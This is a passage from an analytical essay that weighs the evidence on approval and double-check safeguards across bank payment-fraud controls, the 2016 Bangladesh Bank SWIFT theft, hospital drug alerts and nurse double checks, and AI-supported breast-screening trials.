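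Britain's largest banking groups introduced the service from 2020. Losses from redirection rose in 2021 but had halved by 2025, while losses from malicious payees grew by 46% over the same four years. One would expect this if name matching worked against the frauds it can detect. But banks also aimed warnings and advertising at the same frauds, and criminals who found redirection harder may have moved to other scams, which would exaggerate the contrast. Losses from the impersonation of chief executives fit the explanation poorly, because they stayed between £11 million and £14 million a year from 2021 to 2024 and fell by half only in 2025.

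No published evaluation separates the effect of name matching from these other changes. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), covers other measures. It notes that name matching already applied to about 90% of relevant payments before the period it studied, so much of the benefit had probably come earlier. The EU made a similar service, Verification of Payee, compulsory from 9 October 2025. The latest European fraud figures end in 2024, too early to show its effect.

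### Warnings on the screen

A warning works best when it contradicts something specific in the criminal's story. For example, a bank can tell customers that it will never ask them to move money to a "safe account", and a customer who has just been asked to do so may recognise the lie. Losses to criminals impersonating police and bank staff fell by 60% between 2021 and 2025. UK Finance thinks advertising and warnings during payment probably caused the fall, but it does not compare customers who saw a warning with customers who did not.

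UK Finance is much less hopeful about investment scams. Victims who trust the payee are likely to go ahead whatever warning they see, and these scams often begin with small payments that do not look unusual. Losses from them reached a record in 2025. General scam warnings also appear on many legitimate payments, so customers are likely to pay less attention to them over time.

British banks can refuse to refund a customer who took too little care, for example by ignoring a relevant warning. In the 18 months to March 2026 they rejected only 3% of claims for this reason, according to the PSR (2026). Many victims may still have ignored warnings, because banks told Frontier Economics that the standard was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless.

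### Holding payments and making banks liable

A bank can also hold a suspicious payment while it investigates or speaks to the customer. This moves the decision, at least temporarily, to someone the criminal has not been talking to. The bank also knows things the payer does not, such as whether the receiving account is new or has been taking money from many strangers. Which firm receives the payment can also indicate risk. The PSR's *APP scams performance report* (2026) found that firms outside the 14 largest banking groups received 34% of APP fraud by value but handled only 19% of consumer transfers.

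Banks had limited reason to act on this knowledge while customers bore most of the loss. In the EEA, customers still bore about 85% of losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024. Britain changed the incentive in October 2024 by requiring banks to refund most victims of domestic APP fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally.

Frontier Economics compared the first year under this rule with April to December 2023. After adjusting for seasonal patterns, it found that losses from scams over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, had fallen by about 21%, or £73 million a year. UK Finance reports a large rise in APP fraud over roughly the same period because it counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the payment happens. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them,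 so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 concerned payments made before the rule began. This delay also meant that Frontier Economics could not measure how investment scams have changed since then.

The 21% estimate covers everything the banks did. Besides holding payments, they improved their monitoring, rewrote warnings, bought fraud-detection tools and hired specialist staff. One firm, whose programme included holds on riskier payments and new machine-learning models, said its losses were about half what it had forecast. Nobody has measured how much the holds contributed.

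It is also uncertain how much of the fall the rule caused, since it applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. The best evidence that it had an effect is that the firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of this gap may be due to chance, because firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to do better in the next, but interviews with the firms also suggested that the rule contributed.

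Some of the fraud may have moved to international transfers, which the rule does not cover. Losses from those transfers rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. The banks' extra costs were between £44 million and £56 million a year. Frontier Economics estimates the rule's net effect at between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year, if the rule caused all of the international increase and also reduced scams that victims have yet to report. This estimate assumes that fraud would have stayed level without the rule, but Frontier Economics thinks it would probably have grown.

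Holds have to be selective because fraud is rare. In the EEA, about one credit transfer in 50,000 was fraudulent in 2024. Suppose a bank's software held one transfer in 1,000, and that these included 80% of the frauds. Out of a million transfers, it would hold 16 fraudulent and 984 genuine ones, or about 61 genuine payments for each fraud. That may be acceptable if the bank can release a payment after a short conversation, but it would be a poor basis for refusing payments outright.

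The conversation matters because the customer will often defend the payment. Staff told Frontier Economics about "breaking the spell", which means talking to customers directly until they reconsider what they have been told. Branch staff have done something similar for years under the Banking Protocol, a British scheme that trains them to recognise a customer in trouble and call the police. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and returned to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A staff member called the police, who arrested both roofers.

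UK Finance credits the scheme with saving customers £58.8 million in 2025. Transfers made in branches accounted for £35.8 million of APP losses that year. These figures suggest that a trained person who can see the customer stops a good deal of fraud, but they can't be used to calculate the share stopped because they cover different institutions and perhaps different kinds of payment. Most victims now pay from a phone, where no bank staff can see them, and mobile banking accounted for £301.8 million of the losses.

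Faster payments leave less time for this kind of help. According to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*, EU rules give a bank ten seconds to clear or reject an instant payment, and the bank cannot hold it for a person to review. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of fraudulent instant transfers grew faster than the total number of instant transfers, but the value of the fraud grew more slowly than the total value of the transfers.

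### Calling back on a known number

Companies can protect themselves against business email compromise by having an employee phone the supposed sender when a message asks for an unusual payment or changes a supplier's bank details. The employee uses a number the company already had, because a criminal who controls a mailbox does not usually control that number too.

A confirmation call isn't independent if the employee uses the number in the suspicious message, because the criminal will answer. Incoming calls and video links supplied by the other side aren't independent checks either. The person on the phone should also confirm the account number and the amount, since a supplier who is only asked whether they sent an invoice may truthfully say yes even if the payment details are fraudulent.

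None of the British or European figures measure how much fraud is prevented by call-backs, so the argument for them depends on how they work and what they cost. British businesses lost £28 million to false invoices in 1,217 cases in 2025, or about £23,000 a case. If a call costs £10 in staff time and always exposes the fraud, calling pays for itself as long as at least one in 2,300 of the requests checked is fraudulent. A company is more likely to reach that rate if it calls only about new or changed bank details than if it calls about every payment.

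Call-backs are much less useful to victims of fake investments or romance scams, because the number they know is often the criminal's own and whoever answers will confirm the payment.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank. They used SWIFT, the network through which banks send one another payment instructions, to order 35 transfers totaling $951 million from the bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. People helped prevent most of the money from leaving the account.

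The New York Fed first rejected all 35 orders because they lacked information needed for a transfer, according to Reuters' *New York Fed moved $81 mn after rejecting cyber-heist transfers*. The hackers corrected the orders and sent them again. Dark Reading (2016) gives the outcome of the second attempt, and Fortune (2016) the value of the blocked orders:

| Orders | Value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
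| 30 | $850 million | The New York Fed held them for a sanctions review and did not pay |
| 1 | $20 million | Another bank queried a spelling mistake, and the thieves got nothing |
| 4 | $81 million | The money reached accounts in the Philippines |

The sanctions review began by chance. The address of the Philippine bank that was to receive much of the money contained the word "Jupiter". Das and Spicer found in an investigation for Reuters that Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. The match had nothing to do with the theft, but it led the New York Fed to examine the orders more closely. BusinessLIVE (2016) quotes a source who called it a "total fluke" that the Fed did not pay the whole amount. This false alarm from a sanctions filter helped to save $850 million, whereas the one at Citigroup led to the $81 trillion credit.

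The $20 million order was for a non-profit organisation in Sri Lanka, and the hackers had written "fandation" instead of "foundation". Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, noticed the error and asked Bangladesh Bank about it, according to Fortune (2016). Bangladesh Bank then stopped the transfer.

The sanctions review stopped 89% of the attempted theft by value, and the spelling query stopped another 2%. These figures are poor guides to how well such checks usually work, since Bangladesh Bank might have lost nearly the full amount if the bank address had been different and the typist more careful. Four payments still went through, and a Bangladesh Bank official later asked, in an interview published by Fortune (2016), "If you stopped 30 transactions, why did you not stop the others?" The New York Fed checked mainly for money laundering and sanctioned recipients, and its staff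 often paused orders to have typing errors fixed, as Fortune (2016) reported, so they had little reason to treat bad formatting as a sign that the sender was an impostor.

The people who intervened had not heard any story about why the payments were urgent or secret. Deutsche Bank saw a large payment, $20 million, with an odd mistake in it. The New York Fed could compare many orders, whereas the victim of a scam usually sees one payment and the explanation that came with it. Neither bank could tell from the orders alone whether they were genuine. Deutsche Bank found out by asking the owner of the money, who had not ordered the transfer.

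Asking a customer whether he ordered a transfer can expose an order sent by a thief, but not one the customer was tricked into sending. If a Hong Kong bank had telephoned the Arup employee to ask whether he had ordered the 15 transfers, he would have said yes. The bank would have had to ask why he was sending the money and how he knew the request was real, or check with Arup's headquarters.

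## Drug alerts and double checks in hospitals

Approval steps in hospitals mainly guard against honest mistakes, since staff rarely have to worry that a prescription comes from an impostor. When a doctor enters an order, software compares it with the patient's record. If the dose is unusual, or the drug could react badly with an allergy, an illness or another drug, a pop-up describes the problem. The doctor can cancel the order, change it or override the warning, often by picking a reason from a list.

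Most of these warnings are soft blocks, which *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* calls soft stops. A hard stop is the medical version of a hard block, but some let the doctor continue after a further step, such as calling a pharmacist. A pharmacist may also review the order before a nurse gives the drug, and a second nurse must check the dose for many high-risk drugs.

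Researchers have tested drug alerts and double checks in hospitals more thoroughly than banks have tested their own approval steps. They have run randomised trials, planted errors and sent observers to the wards.

### How often doctors override alerts

Doctors override most warnings about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined earlier studies and found an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. A smaller review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%, and the rate remained high even after adjustments greatly reduced the number of alerts.

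A doctor who overrides an alert may still act on it. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where doctors overrode 92.2%. The most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did what they said, more than half of the overrides followed the alert's advice. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* also notes that a doctor may override an alert and later stop one of the drugs or order an electrocardiogram. But picking a reason is also the quickest way to close the alert window, so the log does not show how many doctors followed through.

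Researchers have to read patients' records to find out how many overrides are mistakes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes such a review at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the software left out many unimportant alerts. Prescribers there accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 overrides put patients at greater risk of problems such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

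These figures allow a rough estimate of the catch rate. Suppose the same share of all overrides was appropriate and every accepted alert was correctly accepted. Out of 100 alerts, prescribers would have accepted 40 and wrongly overridden about 19, so they would have caught about 68% of the dangerous orders that triggered an alert. The true figure is lower if they accepted some alerts needlessly, and the heaviest overriders may not be typical. Still, prescribers can evidently override 60% of alerts and have a fairly good catch rate.

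Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of drug alert overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%. Some of that variation probably arose because the people judging the overrides used different standards. Only five of the 44 studies assessed what happened to patients, so it is unknown how much harm inappropriate overrides cause.

Even so, alerts seem to improve prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, almost all of which reported a benefit.

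### Reminders that multiply and repeat

Alert fatigue, the usual explanation for careless overrides, could arise in two ways. Doctors may receive too many warnings to pick out the useful ones, or they may pay less attention to a particular warning after seeing it for months.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on three and a half years of records from a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records covered 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners (nurses who can prescribe). These 112 clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and almost 1,000 drug alerts a year.

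Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, while the rest accepted 26.7%. After adjusting for other differences, Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 25% of reminders would accept about 17.5% with one more per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders repeated for the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, which suggests that overwork was not the main cause.

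The study was an observational comparison of clinicians, so cause and effect may partly run the other way. A reminder that a clinician ignores is likely to reappear at the patient's next visit, so clinicians who ignore more reminders will see more repeats, even if repetition does not make them more likely to ignore reminders.

Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no sign of habituation, as acceptance did not decline over time. But they cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so habituation probably depends on the alert.

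Clinicians accepted only about three in 1,000 drug alerts, so acceptance could hardly fall further. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and doctors 0.2%. In direct tests, removing unimportant alerts has helped less than the 40% acceptance rate among prescribers at the Harvard practices might suggest. When one organisation stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity, acceptance of alerts rose only from about 5.3% to 7.4%.

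The share of alerts that prescribers accept can rise even if they are not paying more attention. Suppose they accept 5 alerts out of 100, and the hospital then removes 40 alerts, of which they had accepted only one. They now accept 4 out of 60, or 6.7%, without having changed their behaviour. Removing useless alerts is still worthwhile because it saves time, but a better measure of success would be the number of dangerous orders that prescribers change.

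The timing of an alert also matters. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. One had opened a chart for a specific purpose when a prompt appeared about the patient's resuscitation instructions. The prompt may have been correct and important, but it interrupted that task.

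### The 38-tablet overdose

In 2013, a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco gave a 16-year-old patient 38½ tablets of an antibiotic instead of one. Robert Wachter, a physician at the university, describes the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

The doctor ordered a dose based on the patient's weight. A pharmacist asked her to re-enter it as 160 milligrams, the amount in one tablet. She typed 160, but the field was set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied 160 by the patient's weight of 38.6 kilograms.

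The doctor and the pharmacist each overrode an overdose alert. A robot packed the tablets. The nurse thought the dose was odd, but when she scanned the tablets, the barcode system confirmed that they matched the order. The patient had a seizure but survived.

The scanner could detect the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but it checked the tablets against the mistaken order, so they matched. That match also gave the nurse a reason to set aside a justified doubt. The pharmacist had the best chance of catching the error because he knew the dose should be 160 milligrams. As in the Citigroup cases, comparing the order with that separate figure would have exposed the mistake, but he saw another overdose alert and dismissed it.

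### A randomised trial of a near-hard stop

A trial at two hospitals in Philadelphia tested whether blocking dangerous orders outright would solve the problem of overrides. It focused on trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic from the San Francisco case. Patients who take it with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, who led the trial, called this one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine.

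Pharmacists at the hospitals already telephoned clinicians who had prescribed the two drugs together, but some clinicians continued to do so. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a test of a stronger measure. Starting in August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident doctors, to two groups. One group continued to receive the pharmacists' calls, while the other saw a pop-up stating that the software would not process the order.

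The researchers called the pop-up a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get around it in two ways. They could phone the pharmacist or record that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. Clinicians who wanted to start warfarin in a patient already taking the antibiotic had to stop the antibiotic first.

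The alert counted as successful if the clinician did not order the same drug again within ten minutes. For the group that received telephone calls, the researchers applied the same test to orders that would have triggered the alert.

| Result | Near-hard stop | Telephone call from a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 985 | 986 |
| Patients whose orders met the alert's conditions | 52 | 44 |
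| Alerts, shown or hypothetical | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the near-hard stop. This is a large effect, but the measure may overstate the alert's benefit. The comparison did not count changes clinicians made more than ten minutes after the order, and a pharmacist's call could easily have come later than that. The alert worked best in the first three months and its effect then declined steadily, but the two groups still differed at the end.

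Many clinicians ordered the drug again despite the block. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, 78 of the 83 repeated orders were for warfarin. Some clinicians may have followed the pop-up's instructions by stopping the antibiotic and then ordering warfarin again.

### Why the ethics board stopped the trial

The researchers looked every month for patients whose treatment the alert had disrupted, and found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two received warfarin late, one by a day and one by three. The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that these delays could have caused.

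The university's ethics board nevertheless considered the delays serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, shortly before it was due to finish. The board had originally hesitated to approve the trial because its members were so sure the alert would work that they thought it might be unethical to leave half the clinicians without it.

Four patients out of 52 is about one in 13, a high rate of disruption for a safety measure. If clinicians in the alert group had reordered as often as the others did, they would have repeated about 85 more orders, so the alert prevented roughly 21 repeated orders for each disrupted treatment. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how many of those orders would have led to serious bleeding, which the researchers did not measure. The board therefore knew that the alert had put four patients at risk, but not how many it had protected.

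Strom and Schinnar accept that the balance of benefit and harm is unclear. Their main conclusion is that hospitals should test such software as carefully as they test drugs, since both can have side effects. The trial supports this well, because even the ethics board that reviewed the plan expected a different problem from the one that occurred.

### When an override protects the patient

The two hospitals continued to rely on pharmacists' calls. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason. A patient with HIV, for example, may need the antibiotic to prevent pneumonia and warfarin to prevent a clot. A doctor who prescribes both and watches closely for bleeding may protect that patient better than software that blocks the order.

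The alert's designers had foreseen this case and provided a quick exception for Pneumocystis pneumonia. Clinicians used it for only seven alerts, and four other patients still went without a drug they needed. A tired resident whose order is blocked may give up on it instead of calling the pharmacy.

Other research is more favourable to alerts but does not remove this concern. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions one study besides the Philadelphia trial that found harm. A hospital introduced an alert to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, and surgical wound infections then increased.

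TechTarget reports on a review of hard stops. The reviewers concluded that hard stops have an important role, but warned that designers should look for possible harms and involve the people who will use them. In one study they covered, clinicians readily accepted the hard stops, probably because they rarely saw one. This is a reason to save hard stops for a few serious dangers, since clinicians who see them constantly will have more reason to look for workarounds.

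Hard stops work best for orders that no patient could need. A ceiling on the number of tablets in a single dose would have stopped the San Francisco overdose with almost no effect on other patients, just as a limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped Citigroup's share order. Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is different because most patients should not get the combination but some need it. A pharmacist can tell these patients apart by asking why the doctor wants both drugs. The Philadelphia trial suggests that calls alone change few orders quickly. A better design, which the trial did not test, might let a first dose go ahead when delay is dangerous while a pharmacist reviews the rest of the treatment.

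### The second nurse

Hospitals also have two nurses check a dose at the bedside to catch mistakes. In an independent double check, each nurse compares the drug with the order and works out the dose without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse supplies the answer, for example by saying "This is five milligrams of morphine. Can you check it?" The second nurse then tends to see what the first one described.

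*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) argues that hospitals should stop making double checks compulsory. It relies heavily on research that Westbrook led in children's hospitals. In a study published in 2021, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children.

The hospital's rules required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1%), a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the remaining 6.5%. If the records had shown only whether two nurses had signed, compliance would have looked excellent.

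A reviewer who did not know which doses two nurses had checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. The reviewer found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. The potential severity of the errors did not differ significantly either. Both rates are high because the study counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy.

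This is good evidence that primed checks achieve much less than hospitals expect, but not proof that they achieve nothing. Only 231 of the doses had no complete double check, so the comparison is imprecise. After adjustment, the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether those work.

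The results were better when nurses chose to ask for a second check. Of 1,577 doses that didn't require one, nurses double-checked 416. These had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they knew when they were unsure. But nurses also asked more often when they were not multitasking, and they may make fewer mistakes then anyway. The researchers adjusted for differences in staff and working conditions, but an observational study can't fully rule out such explanations.

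### Testing independent checks with planted errors

Because nurses rarely check independently on real wards, Westbrook's team set up a randomised simulation. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs, sometimes checking alone and sometimes doing independent double checks. The researchers had planted errors in the drugs and orders.

| Planted errors found | One nurse | Two nurses checking independently |
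|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Adding a second nurse cut the share of errors missed from about 34% to 22%. If the second nurse's misses had been unrelated to the first's, the two together would have missed about 11%, so the second check gave roughly half the benefit of a fully independent one.

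One reason is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Nurses with little experience found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. This loss belongs under A in the formula. Social loafing may explain why the less experienced nurses gained nothing from a partner, although the apparent fall from 73% to 67% could be due to chance.

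Westbrook reports that individual nurses were 10% less likely to detect an error when working in pairs, but omits that double checking raised detection overall. The trial therefore supports abolishing double checks less strongly than the article suggests. The article's practical objection to double checks is stronger. Nurses overwhelmingly told the researchers that independent checks were not feasible on busy wards, and in the simulation these checks took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

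In an earlier simulation, double checking also did better than single checking, but many errors still went undetected. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check*, assigned pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking. Seven of the 21 pairs who double-checked found the planted errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single checks.

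### Doing without the second nurse

Studies of real wards are too few to settle the disagreement. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review that Westbrook co-wrote, found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rules. None of the 13 examined whether double checks reduced harm to patients.

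The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but argued that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that independent checks don't work, but a weaker defence of the primed checks that nurses mostly perform, which take almost as much organising and offer much less protection.

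One children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double checks for most high-risk drugs but kept them for chemotherapy and intravenous feeding. *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024) covered 40 months and 37,968 doses. It found no significant difference between the two arrangements in the rate of reported errors, in deaths or in length of stay. A double check took an average of 9.7 minutes, compared with 1.94 for a single check.

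These results are reassuring, but errors could still have increased moderately. Staff report only the errors they notice, and they may notice fewer without a second nurse. Deaths in intensive care have so many causes that a few more drug errors would be unlikely to change the total. The safest conclusion is that removing the second nurse caused no obvious serious harm and freed a good deal of time for patient care.

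In the Sydney study, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague. Westbrook notes that patients may therefore wait longer for pain relief or urgent antibiotics, and that the second nurse has to leave other work. A compulsory check can thus delay treatment much as the near-hard stop in Philadelphia did, though each delay is shorter and far more common.

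Hospitals could save most of this time by dropping primed checks and asking for independent ones only where a mistake is likely and dangerous. Dose calculations are the best candidates for independent checks. In the Sydney study, most of the benefit of voluntary checks appeared to come from fewer wrong doses (17.3 per 100 when two nurses checked, 29.0 when one did). For a drug whose dose depends on weight, the second nurse could calculate the amount before seeing the first nurse's answer or the quantity the pharmacy had sent. In San Francisco, a nurse who did this would have expected about one tablet and received 38½.

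## Replacing one of two readers in breast screening

In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. They either clear the woman until her next screening, usually within two years, or recall her for further tests. In difficult cases, two radiologists discuss the images and decide together. Swedish researchers have tested using software to do most of the second radiologist's work.

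The harmful action here is clearing a woman who has cancer, and a false rejection is recalling a healthy woman. Doctors call the catch rate sensitivity. The base rate is low, since ordinary screening in Sweden finds about five cancers per 1,000 women.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more for every 2,300 women. The second reading doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

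The second reader is not always independent. In the Swedish region that ran the trial, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, which makes the check more like the primed checks that nurses perform. In Germany the two radiologists work separately, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

### The MASAI trial

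The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled almost 106,000 women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman's images to standard double reading or to a new procedure in which a program called Transpara scored them from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. On images scoring 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists first looked at these images without the marks, but they could see the score from the start.

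People miss more targets when targets are rare, and the design deliberately used this bias. Lång and colleagues expected a high score to make radiologists more willing to recall a woman, and a low score to make them raise fewer false alarms. The program also concentrated the cancers in a small group. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, it gave a score of 10 to only 7% of the images it handled, and radiologists found cancer in one in 14 of these.

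*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results after two years of follow-up.

| MASAI results | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
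|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. Not all of them are reading errors, but in earlier studies about 20–30% looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but this could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presents the difference as a benefit of AI. The researchers mainly wanted to rule out a serious increase. They had decided beforehand to accept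 up to 20% more interval cancers, given the lighter workload, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that standard.

The 76 extra cancers found at screening are a clearer difference, but their meaning is less certain. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Some of the additional 65 were probably slow-growing cancers that standard screening would have found at the next round, and finding those early may help. Others might never have caused illness, in which case treating them does only harm.

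Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not invaded the surrounding tissue and in some cases never would. But about half of these were high-grade, and the extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. We would expect this if the program helped radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier. The next screening round should give a better idea of how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm.

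Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. At 50 readings an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, this would save almost 1,000 hours, though nobody measured the actual time. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

### What made up for the missing reader

MASAI tested removing one of the two human checks for about 92% of the images in the AI group. A radiologist still looked at every image and made every decision to recall, so the trial did not test removing both checks.

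The trial also made two changes at once, removing the second reader for most women and giving the remaining readers the program's scores and marks. No group had a single reader without AI, or two readers with AI for every image, so the trial cannot separate the two effects. In the earlier meta-analysis, one reader found 0.44 fewer cancers per 1,000 women than two. At that rate, dropping the second reader for everyone would have missed roughly 23 cancers in a group of this size. The AI group instead found 76 more, so the program seems to have contributed much more to detection than the readers it replaced.

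One reason may be that the program and the radiologists miss different cancers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* covers 95 cancers. Fifteen were each missed by at least one human first reader, and the program missed eight. Four of the 15 appeared on the image as an asymmetry or a denser patch of tissue, and the program missed no cancers of that kind. These numbers are small, but they suggest the program is a more independent check than another radiologist would be.

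Radiologists also corrected the program by dismissing many of its warnings. Among the first 80,000 women, it flagged 490 images as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have increased recalls in the AI group by about a third, and most of the additional women were probably healthy.

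They also had information that the program lacked. Of the 440 women they recalled despite a score of 9 or less, 114 had reported a symptom such as a lump.

The screening programme in the Capital Region of Denmark had similar results in ordinary practice after it switched to a single reader for about 70% of its images. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* compares about 60,000 women screened before the change with 58,000 screened after it. The share of women in whom radiologists found cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. This is weaker evidence than the trial because other things may have changed between the two periods.

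### Low-risk images that nobody reads

In the first MASAI analysis, radiologists read 30,464 images with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers. That is about 5,000 images, or 100 hours of reading, for each cancer. Leaving these images unread would have cut the readings in the AI group by about two thirds.

Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, tested this idea on 31,301 women, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. They put every woman's images through two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the other, the version of Transpara used in Sweden classified images with scores of 1 to 7 as normal without human review, and two radiologists read the rest with Transpara's help.

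| Córdoba trial | Two readers without AI | Low-risk images unread |
|---|---|---|
| Images that nobody read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found, scores 1–7 | 11 | 0 |
| Cancers found, scores 8–10 | 187 | 228 |
| All cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False positive rate | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The AI procedure found 30 more cancers with 64% fewer readings. The whole gain came from the images that radiologists still read, where AI support helped them find 41 more. The procedure missed 11 cancers by leaving the low-risk images unread. If radiologists had used the program and also kept reading those images, they might have found all 239. Leaving them unread is meant to free radiologists for other work, which may prevent more harm than the 11 missed cancers would cause, but the trial did not measure this.

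The AI procedure also recalled more healthy women. Its recall rate was 15% higher in relative terms, well above the 5% margin the researchers had set in advance.

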